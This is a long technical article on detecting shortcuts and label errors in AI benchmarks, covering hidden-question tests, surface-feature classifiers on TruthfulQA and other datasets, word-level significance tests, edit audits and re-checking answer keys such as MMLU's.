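The number of items limits what the test can detect. With 1,000 independent true/false items, a classifier that only guesses will usually score between 47% and 53%. With 100 items the range is 40% to 60%, so a substantial leak could go undetected.

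Prompting a model without training it can also greatly understate how many items can be answered from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, only the options from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The model got 23% right when prompted and 41% after training on options from other items. They also tested GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag on which prompted models do worse with only the options. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

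A prompted model can also score above chance by favoring one option position, regardless of the options' content. Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model, chose option A on 92% of the filtered Ukrainian exam questions when it saw only the options. Because A is correct slightly more often than the other options, the model scored 29.2%, which looks like a small leak. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores content, moving the correct option doesn't change how often it chooses each position, so its four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%. On this measure, GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance, but 14 of the 18 models were within 3.1 points of chance.

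### How TruthfulQA's first multiple-choice form failed

TruthfulQA is a good test case because its makers have already repaired it once. They designed its 817 questions for free-form answers and wrote several correct and incorrect reference answers to each, many of them paraphrases, so that graders could recognise different wordings. They also used these answers to build a multiple-choice version, with one correct option and usually four or five wrong ones per question. Testers originally computed the model's probability for each option separately. Later, they commonly showed the model all the options at once, which let it compare them.

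Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that comparing the answer options can reveal the correct one without the question. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. A second trick is to pick the odd one out, which here is the correct answer, the loss of innocence in children.

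Combining the two tricks would in theory give 79.6% accuracy on 256 items with the question hidden, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Turner later noted that the 79.6% may be slightly too high because the first trick contained a logical error, which Alex Cloud had pointed out. A program that used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks scored 66.6%.

*New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a response from the benchmark's creators, describes a two-choice version. Each question's incorrect answer was picked by hand to state the misconception and, where possible, resemble the correct answer in format and length. The paper also argues that models had not exploited the old version much, because nearly all the models tested scored higher on the new one. If the extra options had been giving answers away, capable models should have scored higher on the old version.

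This argument is weak because a guess is much more likely to be right with two options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It would score 80% on the new form and about 69% on the old one. If the odd-one-out trick also gave it the right answer to a quarter of the questions it didn't know, its old score would rise to 77%, still below its new one. Models could therefore have used the tricks fairly often and still produced the same pattern.

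### Six features that predict the true answer

The two-choice version removed the paraphrases but left other differences between true and false answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited its 790 pairs (27 of the original questions had no suitable incorrect answer). They measured six features of each answer and ignored the question:

- the number of negation words, such as "no", "not" and "nothing"
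- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the rate of hedges, such as "probably" and "might"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the share of the words that are different from one another

A logistic regression used each answer's features to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. In five-fold cross-validation, with both answers to a question always in the same fold, it classified 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly. The AUC was 0.715 (95% interval 0.688 to 0.738). Shuffled labels gave an average AUC of 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real result.

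An above-chance score does not by itself identify the clue, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes. Namjoo and colleagues therefore removed one group of features at a time:

| Features used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Without the two negation features | 58.2% | 0.592 |
| Without hedges | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Without the three length and vocabulary features | 68.5% | 0.674 |

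Negation is clearly the most important cue for telling true answers from false ones. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. About a quarter of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The makers tried to match true and false answers in length and were fairly successful, with averages of 9.4 and 8.6 words, but they did not match negation in the same way.

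### The range across other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Text the classifier received | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and made-up answers | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |
| MedHallu | Correct and made-up medical answers | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
| TruthfulQA, two-choice | True and false answers | 0.715 | 0.688–0.738 |
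| MultiNLI | Hypotheses | 0.641 | 0.628–0.655 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses | 0.591 | 0.578–0.605 |
| FEVER | Claims | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 |
| BoolQ | Questions without the passage | 0.525 | 0.505–0.546 |
| PIQA | Answers about everyday physical tasks | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
| RTE, a small NLI set | Hypotheses | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

HaluEval QA is almost useless as a two-way test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length and vocabulary features, the classifier's AUC falls to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, contains 10,000 items copied from HaluEval QA among its 14,900 test items, and the classifier has an AUC of 0.971 on those. In MedHallu, length alone gives an AUC of 0.710, so other differences in style also matter. In both HaluEval QA and MedHallu, a language model wrote the wrong answers but not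 the right ones. The invented benchmark has a similar fault, because editors changed only the false sentences.

At the other end of the range, PIQA's result is statistically detectable (p = 0.021) but too small to matter, with an accuracy of 50.2%. RTE has the lowest AUC in the table, but it has only 277 items, so its interval is wide enough to include 0.559, the AUC of ANLI, another NLI benchmark. The test could therefore have missed a leak of that size.

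These results also come from one set of features, chosen with TruthfulQA in mind. SNLI looks only mildly affected when tested with them, but RoBERTa predicted 71.6% of its three-way labels from the hypotheses. A language model also did better than the simple classifier on TruthfulQA itself. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on half of the two-choice pairs, without the questions, and it chose correctly on 83% of the other half, 14 points above the classifier. Qwen3-4B saw both options and may have known some of the facts, so the difference does not have to come from further clues in the form of the answers.

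### When a strong model can work out the question

A strong model may succeed without the question because of its ability rather than a flaw in the items. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options for 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

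The researchers then examined 180 reasoning traces (the text in which a model works towards its answer) from ARC and found five strategies: models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false in themselves, looked for what the options had in common, guessed the missing question, or used shallow tricks such as picking the "messiest" number. Shallow tricks were associated with wrong answers. When a model guessed the question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%.

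These traces are useful but imperfect evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks, including planting obvious clues in the options and confirming that the traces mentioned them, but they still treat the traces as soft evidence. They also could not rule out that models had seen some of the questions in training, although no guessed question exactly matched the original.

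Some items were plainly faulty. One asked which of four objects would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

In other items, the options can be judged without the question. One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a child under 14 may legally do. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is to perform "various everyday transactions". A model that knows the civil code can recognise the correct phrase. The item is reasonable for testing legal knowledge but poor for testing whether a model can apply the law to a question.

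Whether answering correctly with the question hidden is a flaw depends on the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In a reading test, a model should need the passage, so inferring its content from the options defeats the purpose. In a test of general knowledge, recognising that three options are false uses much the same knowledge as answering the question. Even then, the score may overstate how well the model would do without options, because the options indicate what the question is about.

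### BenchMarker's estimate for TruthfulQA

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) is a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice questions for online copies, shortcuts and writing errors. Its shortcut test is designed to distinguish between models inferring the hidden question and models guessing the answer by a trick. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The majority choice counts as the answer, and another language model call checks whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The test flags an item as having a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong.

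On TruthfulQA, the three models together chose correctly on 83% of items, which happens to match Qwen3-4B's figure. After BenchMarker excluded items whose question had been guessed correctly, only 6% remained. Removing the items it flagged across twelve benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

The 6% is uncertain because it depends on a judge that agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation set (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61). BenchMarker left about 77% of TruthfulQA's items out of the 6% because the guessed question seemed to match the hidden one. If the judge was wrong about a tenth of those, the share of items with shortcuts would be about 14%.

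Second, a correct guess about the question does not show how the model chose its answer. Many of TruthfulQA's options repeat most of the question. One true answer begins with "Nothing happens" and then describes a person gazing at their reflection in a lake. A model could choose this answer because of the word "nothing" and then reconstruct the question from the rest of the sentence, and BenchMarker would find no shortcut. The test can also wrongly count an item as flawed when a model knows which option is true but guesses a different question.

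### Why both results can be right

BenchMarker's 6% and the six-feature classifier's 68.9% are compatible because they measure different things. The classifier's result shows that a clue is available across the dataset. BenchMarker estimates how often strong models find the right answer without also working out the question. The answer about the reflection contributes to both results. The classifier can use the word "nothing", while a strong model can work out the question and answer it using the fact that staring at a reflection is harmless.

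So we can't read the 6% as the share of items that contain a clue, or the 68.9% as the share that strong models solve by using one. The two studies also appear to have used different versions of the benchmark. BenchMarker sampled 409 questions, about half of the original 817, whereas Namjoo and colleagues audited the two-choice pairs.

The surface-feature result is more serious for anybody who trains on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on its answers, each using the internal representations of a different language model. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs that reversed the surface clues. The false answers were longer, hedged and began with a negation, while the true ones were short positive statements. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly on 27% of these pairs, compared with 63% of new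 pairs with natural wording.

Some of the drop may come from the strange wording of the false answers, such as "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". But a score as low as 27% would be hard to explain unless the model relied on the clues. The result does not show that a chatbot without such training uses the clues when it takes the test.

Negation may also be the natural way to answer these questions, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, "No" is the right answer, and a benchmark of real misconceptions will contain many such cases. The correlation between negation and truth is then a property of the population, like the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews. It still limits what we can conclude from the score, because a model that denies every surprising claim will do well on TruthfulQA without knowing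 which claims are false. A careful user would want some questions where the sceptical answer is wrong.

### Having a clue and using it

A model that could answer from a clue may still use the rest of the item. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI. Its accuracy was 70% with only the hypotheses and 91% with the premises as well. They then took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and edited the premises by hand so that the same hypotheses needed different labels.

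In one item, the premise is that a girl walks an ox through a green field and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment. As with contrast sets, a model that ignored the edit would keep its old answer.

RoBERTa averaged about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, so it was clearly using the premises. It scored only 42% on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The average is well below its usual 91%, which suggests that the clues still misled it at times, although the edited items may have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input test is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, not proof that they are. RoBERTa is an old model, but the same logic applies to current ones.

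The best way to find out whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue and keep the right answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the agent's work but leaves the error in place, so a change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. In TruthfulQA, a tester could remove the negation from "Nothing happens to you" by rewording it as "You stay exactly as you were", and show the question as usual. If accuracy falls on many such items, the model was relying on negation.

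### What a clean result leaves open

A partial-input test can only find clues in the part of the item that remains visible. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with an extreme dataset, for which they made three copies of each SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A model that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, since each hypothesis appears once with every label, but a model that also sees the premise can find the answer there.

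Testing the premises alone would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues built a second dataset with a code word in each sentence. If the premise contains A, for example, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F, and neutral when it contains D. The pair of code words determines the label, but neither word predicts it alone. A partial-input test would therefore find no problem with either sentence, although the full item is trivial to solve.

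The invented benchmark could have a similar problem. Suppose editors tend to make false dates too late in sentences about bridges and too early in sentences about battles. The year or the topic alone might not predict whether a sentence is false, but a late year in a sentence about a bridge would suggest that it is.

Feng and colleagues also found a smaller effect of this kind in the real SNLI data. BERT was 70.1% accurate when given only the hypotheses. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had previously missed. Given the word "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact, but the noun is some evidence about the scene, so part of the gain could come from reasonable inference.

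The answer format can also make a benchmark appear free of clues. Ovcharov ran the hidden-question test on the four-option items of LEXam, a set of law exams, and models scored at chance. The options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question. Hiding the question therefore cannot reveal whether the statements themselves contain clues.

### Reading the results together

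The first step is to compare a model's score with the question hidden to its ordinary score. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA items without written reasoning, they scored almost as well with only the options as with the full items, so their ordinary scores may depend little on the questions. A wide gap is reassuring, but it does not show that every correct answer depended on the question.

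The results from the form-only classifier and the strong model can then be interpreted together. In the table, "above chance" means that the interval excludes chance and the difference is large enough to matter. "Right" means that the strong model usually guesses the hidden question correctly on the items it solves, and "wrong" means that it does not usually do so.

| Form-only classifier | Strong model, question hidden | Likely meaning | What to do next |
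|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance, right | A clue exists, but the model may be using knowledge | Change the clue, keep the answer, and retest with the question shown |
| Above chance | Above chance, wrong | The model may well be using the clue | Rewrite the affected items before relying on the score |
| Above chance | Near chance | The model did not find the clue, but training could teach it | Fix the clue before releasing any training items |
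| Near chance | Above chance, right | The options can be judged on their own or reveal the question | Accept this in a knowledge test, but not in a reading test |
| Near chance | Above chance, wrong | The clue is outside the counted features, or the model knows the subject or has memorised the items | Read the solved items, add features, and search for copies online |
| Near chance | Near chance | Neither model found a clue in the visible part | Report the intervals, then hide a different part and test combinations |

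## Testing single words and the record of edits

A partial-input test can show that a benchmark contains clues, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. To decide what to rewrite, a team needs to know which features predict the label and which of those correlations could be due to chance.

### Why mutual information misleads for rare words

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find words in SNLI that help predict an item's label. When the labels are equally common, PMI ranks words by the share of items containing them that have the label.

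Suppose "not" occurs in 100 items of the invented benchmark, and 65 of those are false. Its PMI with "false" is log(0.65/0.5) = 0.26. A word that occurs only once, in a false sentence, has a PMI of log(1/0.5) = 0.69, the highest possible. About half of all words that occur once would have this value even if the editors had no habits, so the top of a list ranked by PMI would be mostly noise.

Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which prevents this in a dataset of 550,000 pairs but outweighs the real counts in a small one. In the invented benchmark, it would turn 65 out of 100 (65%) into 165 out of 300 (55%).

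Another remedy is to give frequent words more weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) tests two ways of doing this with pairs of adjacent words in SNLI. Weighting by the raw count ranked "in the" first for contradiction, though only 42% of its 33,127 occurrences were in contradictions. Weighting by the logarithm of the count ranked "nobody is" first, and all 1,784 of its occurrences were in contradictions.

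Ranking with the logarithm gives a better list of phrases that reveal the answer. "In the" occurs so often that chance cannot explain a share of 42% where 33% is expected, so Román Jaimes isn't quite right to dismiss it as noise. Neither ranking has a cut-off that separates habits from chance patterns.

### A test that allows for frequency

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test that takes account of both the size of a deviation and the number of items behind it:

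z = (observed share − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of items with the word. For "not", z = (0.65 − 0.5) / √(0.25/100) = 3.0.

The p₀(1 − p₀)/n under the root is the variance of the observed share. An earlier derivation in the same paper squares a factor in this variance, apparently by mistake. With no bias, that gives 1/(16n) instead of 1/(4n), which would double every z.

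If the team had picked "not" in advance and tested nothing else, any z above 2.33 would be significant at the 1% level. But a team that tests 2,000 words at that level should expect about 20 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.4, so "not" is no longer significant.

Now suppose the benchmark is four times as large and the editors have the same habit. "Not" occurs in 400 items, 260 of them false, and z = 6.0. The habit is just as useful to a model in both versions, but the test detects it only in the larger one. At a threshold of 4.4, these are the smallest numbers of false items that would pass:

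| Items with the word | False items needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 100 | 73 | 73% |
| 400 | 245 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 570 | 57% |

If the editors' habit makes 65% of sentences with "not" false in the long run, the test has about a 6% chance of detecting it with 100 such sentences and about a 95% chance with 400. A word that appears in fewer than 18 items can't reach significance even if all of them are false, though an exact binomial test is more accurate than the z-test for words this rare. A small benchmark may therefore contain many clues even if no word is significant.

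A small team can detect imbalance more easily by running fewer tests. If it names five suspect words before looking at the data, the z threshold drops to 2.9, and "not" exceeds it. It can also count related words together. If "not", "no", "never" and similar words occur in 250 items, 65% of them false, z is 4.7. Either way, the team should report a confidence interval as well as whether the result exceeds the threshold. For 65 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 74%, so falling below the threshold would not prove balance.

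### What the test found in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues tested each of the roughly 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because there are three labels. Even with the Bonferroni correction, they found far more biased words than a PMI ranking would suggest. The two words with the strongest evidence for the neutral label were "for" and "to". For entailment, the top word was "there", and "near" came fifth.

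These words are so common that a slight preference for one label is enough to pass the test. By the formula, a word that occurs 10,000 times passes if about 36% of its occurrences have the same label. "For" and "to" may well come from the purposes that workers added to make neutral hypotheses, and "there" from sentences such as "There are animals outdoors".

Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance of a word separately, which slightly overstates the evidence when a word occurs twice in one item. They also ran the test on a random 24% of the data, and many fewer words passed. The workers' habits were the same, so the bias was still present but harder to detect in the smaller dataset.

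To test whether models had learned these cues, the researchers took the 50 words with the highest z for each label and the 50 with the lowest. They gave each word on its own to ALBERT, a small model trained on SNLI, and recorded the probability it assigned to the label. On average, this probability was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. ALBERT had clearly learned the associations, but a single word is an unusual input, and the result doesn't show how much the word matters in a full sentence.

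The evidence for larger models was less clear. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on words and word pairs from 19 benchmarks. The classifiers predicted the labels of some benchmarks well but did no better than chance on others. On the benchmarks where they did well, many of the tested language models were more accurate on the items the classifiers labelled correctly. But some models showed no such gap in accuracy, and gaps also appeared on benchmarks where the classifiers did badly. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

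### Clues in combinations of words

The z-test checks one feature at a time. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show what this misses with four items: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs equally often under both labels, yet a model could label every item correctly by memorising the pairs, and would then fail on "not very good".

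A team can add word pairs, sentence length, opening words and other features to the list. *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2022) collects 68 possible measures. But each addition raises the Bonferroni threshold, so a single classifier that uses all the features works better for a small benchmark, because it counts as one test.

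Removing features from that classifier helps to locate the clue, but when features overlap, one can mask the effect of removing another. When Namjoo and colleagues dropped the count of negation words from their TruthfulQA classifier, its AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.641. Dropping the feature for answers that begin with a negation left it at 0.714. The count already includes those opening negations, so the second result doesn't show that they are harmless.

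### Words that should be informative

The main objection to testing single words is that some words ought to predict the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not.

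Eisenstein then works through a toy grammar in which sentences have a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Even if reviewers like all foods equally, the verb and the adjective are both uncorrelated with the label only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones use negation. Real language almost never has this balance, so some words will fail the test in any large enough dataset. Somebody who knows the task has to decide which failures matter.

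Gardner and colleagues answer that it depends on the ability being tested. A program that sorts real reviews may use "amazing", but a test of understanding should not reward it. This is a good answer, but they don't always apply it, and they also rely on knowledge of the task. In data on which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, "of" after "have" almost always attaches to the noun, and they do not count this as an artifact because grammar nearly determines the attachment.

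*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are necessary for a label from features that are sufficient for it. In the invented benchmark, "not" can be necessary for the label "false", because deleting it from "The bridge did not open in 1932" makes the sentence true. But it isn't sufficient, because "The bridge did not open until 1932" is true. A model has to consider "not", but it should not be able to answer from that word alone. If "not" has a high z, the team should balance its use rather than ban it.

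### Auditing the record of edits

Finished items show only the result of editing. If the team keeps each source sentence beside its edited version, with the editor's identity and the label before and after the edit, it can look for habits in the edits.

The simplest check is to compute each feature's edit sensitivity, the share of edits that change the label. Gardner and colleagues did this for the words in BoolQ and IMDb. A natural extension is to apply the z-test to the result, with one half as the expected share. If 40 edited sentences contain "first" and 30 of them are false, z is 3.2. Another is to separate the words that editors inserted from those they left alone, since inserted words are the most likely to depend on the label. As far as the published work goes, both extensions are proposals.

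Researchers can also test the words that editors left alone. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from film reviews, trained classifiers on the remaining text, and tested them on complete original reviews. Three simple classifiers scored between 58% and 60%, even though the remaining text fit either label. BERT scored 49%, no better than guessing. Clues that remain after this deletion come from the source text, not from the editors.

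A team can also train a classifier to tell edited text from unedited text. Kaushik and colleagues published such a test, with these accuracies:

| Classifier | Film reviews | SNLI, revised premises | SNLI, revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Support vector machine | 67.4% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| BERT | 77.3% | 64.8% | 69.7% |

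Edits were easy to detect in the reviews but not in the SNLI sentences. Short sentences contain less evidence of editing. Crowd workers had also written the original hypotheses, so the old and new text may have had a similar style. A hired editor's changes to an encyclopedia sentence might be easier to detect. In the first version of the invented benchmark, a classifier that detects edits also detects the false sentences.

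*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) trains a network on the same film reviews to mark the individual words that suggest an edit, which would give a team specific words to correct. Once editors have changed every sentence, there is no unedited text to compare, so the classifier should instead try to distinguish edits that made a sentence false from edits that kept it true. This test is also a proposal, though it follows directly from the theory.

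Comparing editors can reveal habits that cancel out in the pooled data. Suppose two editors each produce 40 sentences with "only", and 30 of one editor's are false but 18 of the other's. Together 60% are false, which gives a z of just 1.8, while the difference between the two editors has a z of 2.7. The closest published comparison is in *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian NLI dataset with separate test sets by lay writers and experts. Links between words and labels were generally stronger in the lay data, where the top three words were all negations, compared with one of the top three in the expert data. Those people wrote whole sentences instead of editing existing ones, so the test on individual editors remains a proposal.

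The same is true of testing on held-out editors, which would adapt the comparison Geva and colleagues ran on question writers. A drop in accuracy on a held-out editor's items would suggest that the clue comes from individual editors' habits. If accuracy is above chance and does not drop, the clue probably comes from something the editors share, such as the instructions.

This comparison can be very noisy. In CommonsenseQA, Geva and colleagues held out groups of writers with roughly 40 to 100 questions each, and the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. With ten editors producing 100 items each, the team would detect only large personal habits.

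### Finding unknown artifacts automatically

All these tests need a list of features, and people tend to list the ones they already suspect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model draw up the list. Their method has four main steps:

1. Show a language model small batches of items without labels, and ask for surface patterns that have nothing to do with the task. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any item.
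2. Run the code on the data and test every pattern against every label. The correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns that pass, which is less strict than Bonferroni.
3. Repeat the test on items set aside at the start, and keep only the patterns that pass again.
4. Have a language model rewrite some items so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. If the tested model then gives the suspect label a clearly lower probability, it was using the pattern.

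The method selected ten patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI items, including word overlap, associated with entailment, and negation, associated with contradiction. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

In a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, which are legitimate evidence of toxicity. By contrast, the ten automatically discovered patterns covered six of the eight identity groups the dataset tracks, such as religions, and mentioning a group should not make a comment toxic. On film reviews, rewriting had no significant effect on BERT's predictions for any of the patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the task measures sentiment words.

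In a manual check, 6 of 100 rewrites did not keep the right answer. A rewrite also often removes several patterns at once, so the method overstates the effect of each. It misses anything that a line of code can't express, such as topic or style. On one part of RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, and Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data were clean or the patterns inadequate.

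Sparse autoencoders might fill this gap. These networks break down a model's internal representation of a text or image into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses them to find bias in image datasets, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses them to generate hypotheses about text for social scientists. Applying them to a hand-edited text benchmark would be new.

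The main obstacle for a benchmark of 1,000 items is its small size. Setting aside half of the items for the repeat test leaves about 50 sentences with "not" in each half, and z falls from 3.0 to 2.1. A small team could still have a language model suggest patterns from a few dozen trial edits, choose the five most plausible, and test only those on the finished set.

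## Re-checking labels and wording

Tests on words and edits find patterns across a dataset, but they can't show whether a particular item's label is right. Somebody has to check that by reading the item and working out the answer again.

### How to re-check items

1. Draw a random sample from the finished benchmark. Items that look suspicious will contain more errors, but their error rate can't stand in for that of the whole set.

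2. Hide the old label. Judges who see an answer may drift towards it, just as post-editors stay close to a draft. In the invented benchmark, judges should also not know which sentences the editors changed.

3. Give each item to at least two judges who work separately. With only one judge, the team can't tell the judge's mistakes from the benchmark's.

4. Record a reason for each rejected label. *MMLU-Redux*, an expert re-check of part of MMLU that *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes, separates wrong keys from unclear questions, unclear options, questions with no correct answer and questions with several. Grading faults need a category too. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

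5. Settle disputes by going back to the evidence. A third person can read both judges' reasons, without their names, and check them against a reliable source.

Raw agreement between judges can be misleadingly high. Suppose two judges each reject 10 of 200 labels, with only five rejections in common. They agree on 190 labels, or 95%, but two judges who each rejected 5% of labels at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47. The error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%, depending on how the judges settle their ten disagreements.

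People should probably assign the reasons for errors, even if a model helps find them. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people sorted 179 reasoning failures by cause and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66. Neither agreed with the original model judge much beyond chance (kappa below 0.1).

### How many items to check

If judges find 10 wrong labels in 200 random items, the estimated error rate is 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small percentages, gives the range of rates that fit this result:

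[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of items checked and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 in 200 it runs from about 3% to 9%, so a benchmark of 1,000 items might contain 30 wrong labels or 90. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows:

| Items checked | Wrong labels found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
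| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 800 | 40 | 3.7% to 6.7% |

Finding no errors in 200 items would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.9%. The formula is meant for very large benchmarks, so a team that checks 800 of its 1,000 items can estimate their error rate more precisely than the last row suggests.

The interval also doesn't account for the judges' mistakes. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and the judges miss a fifth of these and reject 2% of the correct ones. They would reject 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9% of labels, and about a third of those rejections would be mistaken. Checking each rejected label against a source would catch the mistaken rejections.

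### Using models to find wrong keys

Reading random items is a slow way to find errors when most labels are right. It is quicker to run several strong models and read only the questions on which they all disagree with the answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this in December 2026 with 5,406 MMLU questions and twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as EconoTimes reported in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

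All twelve models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the answer key listed a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. In one typical error, the answer listed in the key was that US net exports and GDP both fall when someone imports an entertainment system from China. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

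This method finds errors very efficiently but misses many. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. All the models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of these, so the method missed 51, or 60%. Adding those 51 to the 63 gives 114 known errors, or 2.1% of the questions. At that rate, 69 random questions would contain one or two wrong keys instead of 63. The 2.1% is a minimum because both searches may have missed other errors.

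One dissenting model is enough to keep a wrong key off the list. A team could instead read every question on which most models' answers differ from the key, but this would still miss errors that the models share with the key. This can happen when the models reproduce the question writer's misconception or learned the wrong key from a public copy of the benchmark. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for flaws using the probabilities that models assign to each option. Its signals picked out flawed questions better than random inspection did, but found only two to four of the nine that experts had identified among 373 MMLU questions.

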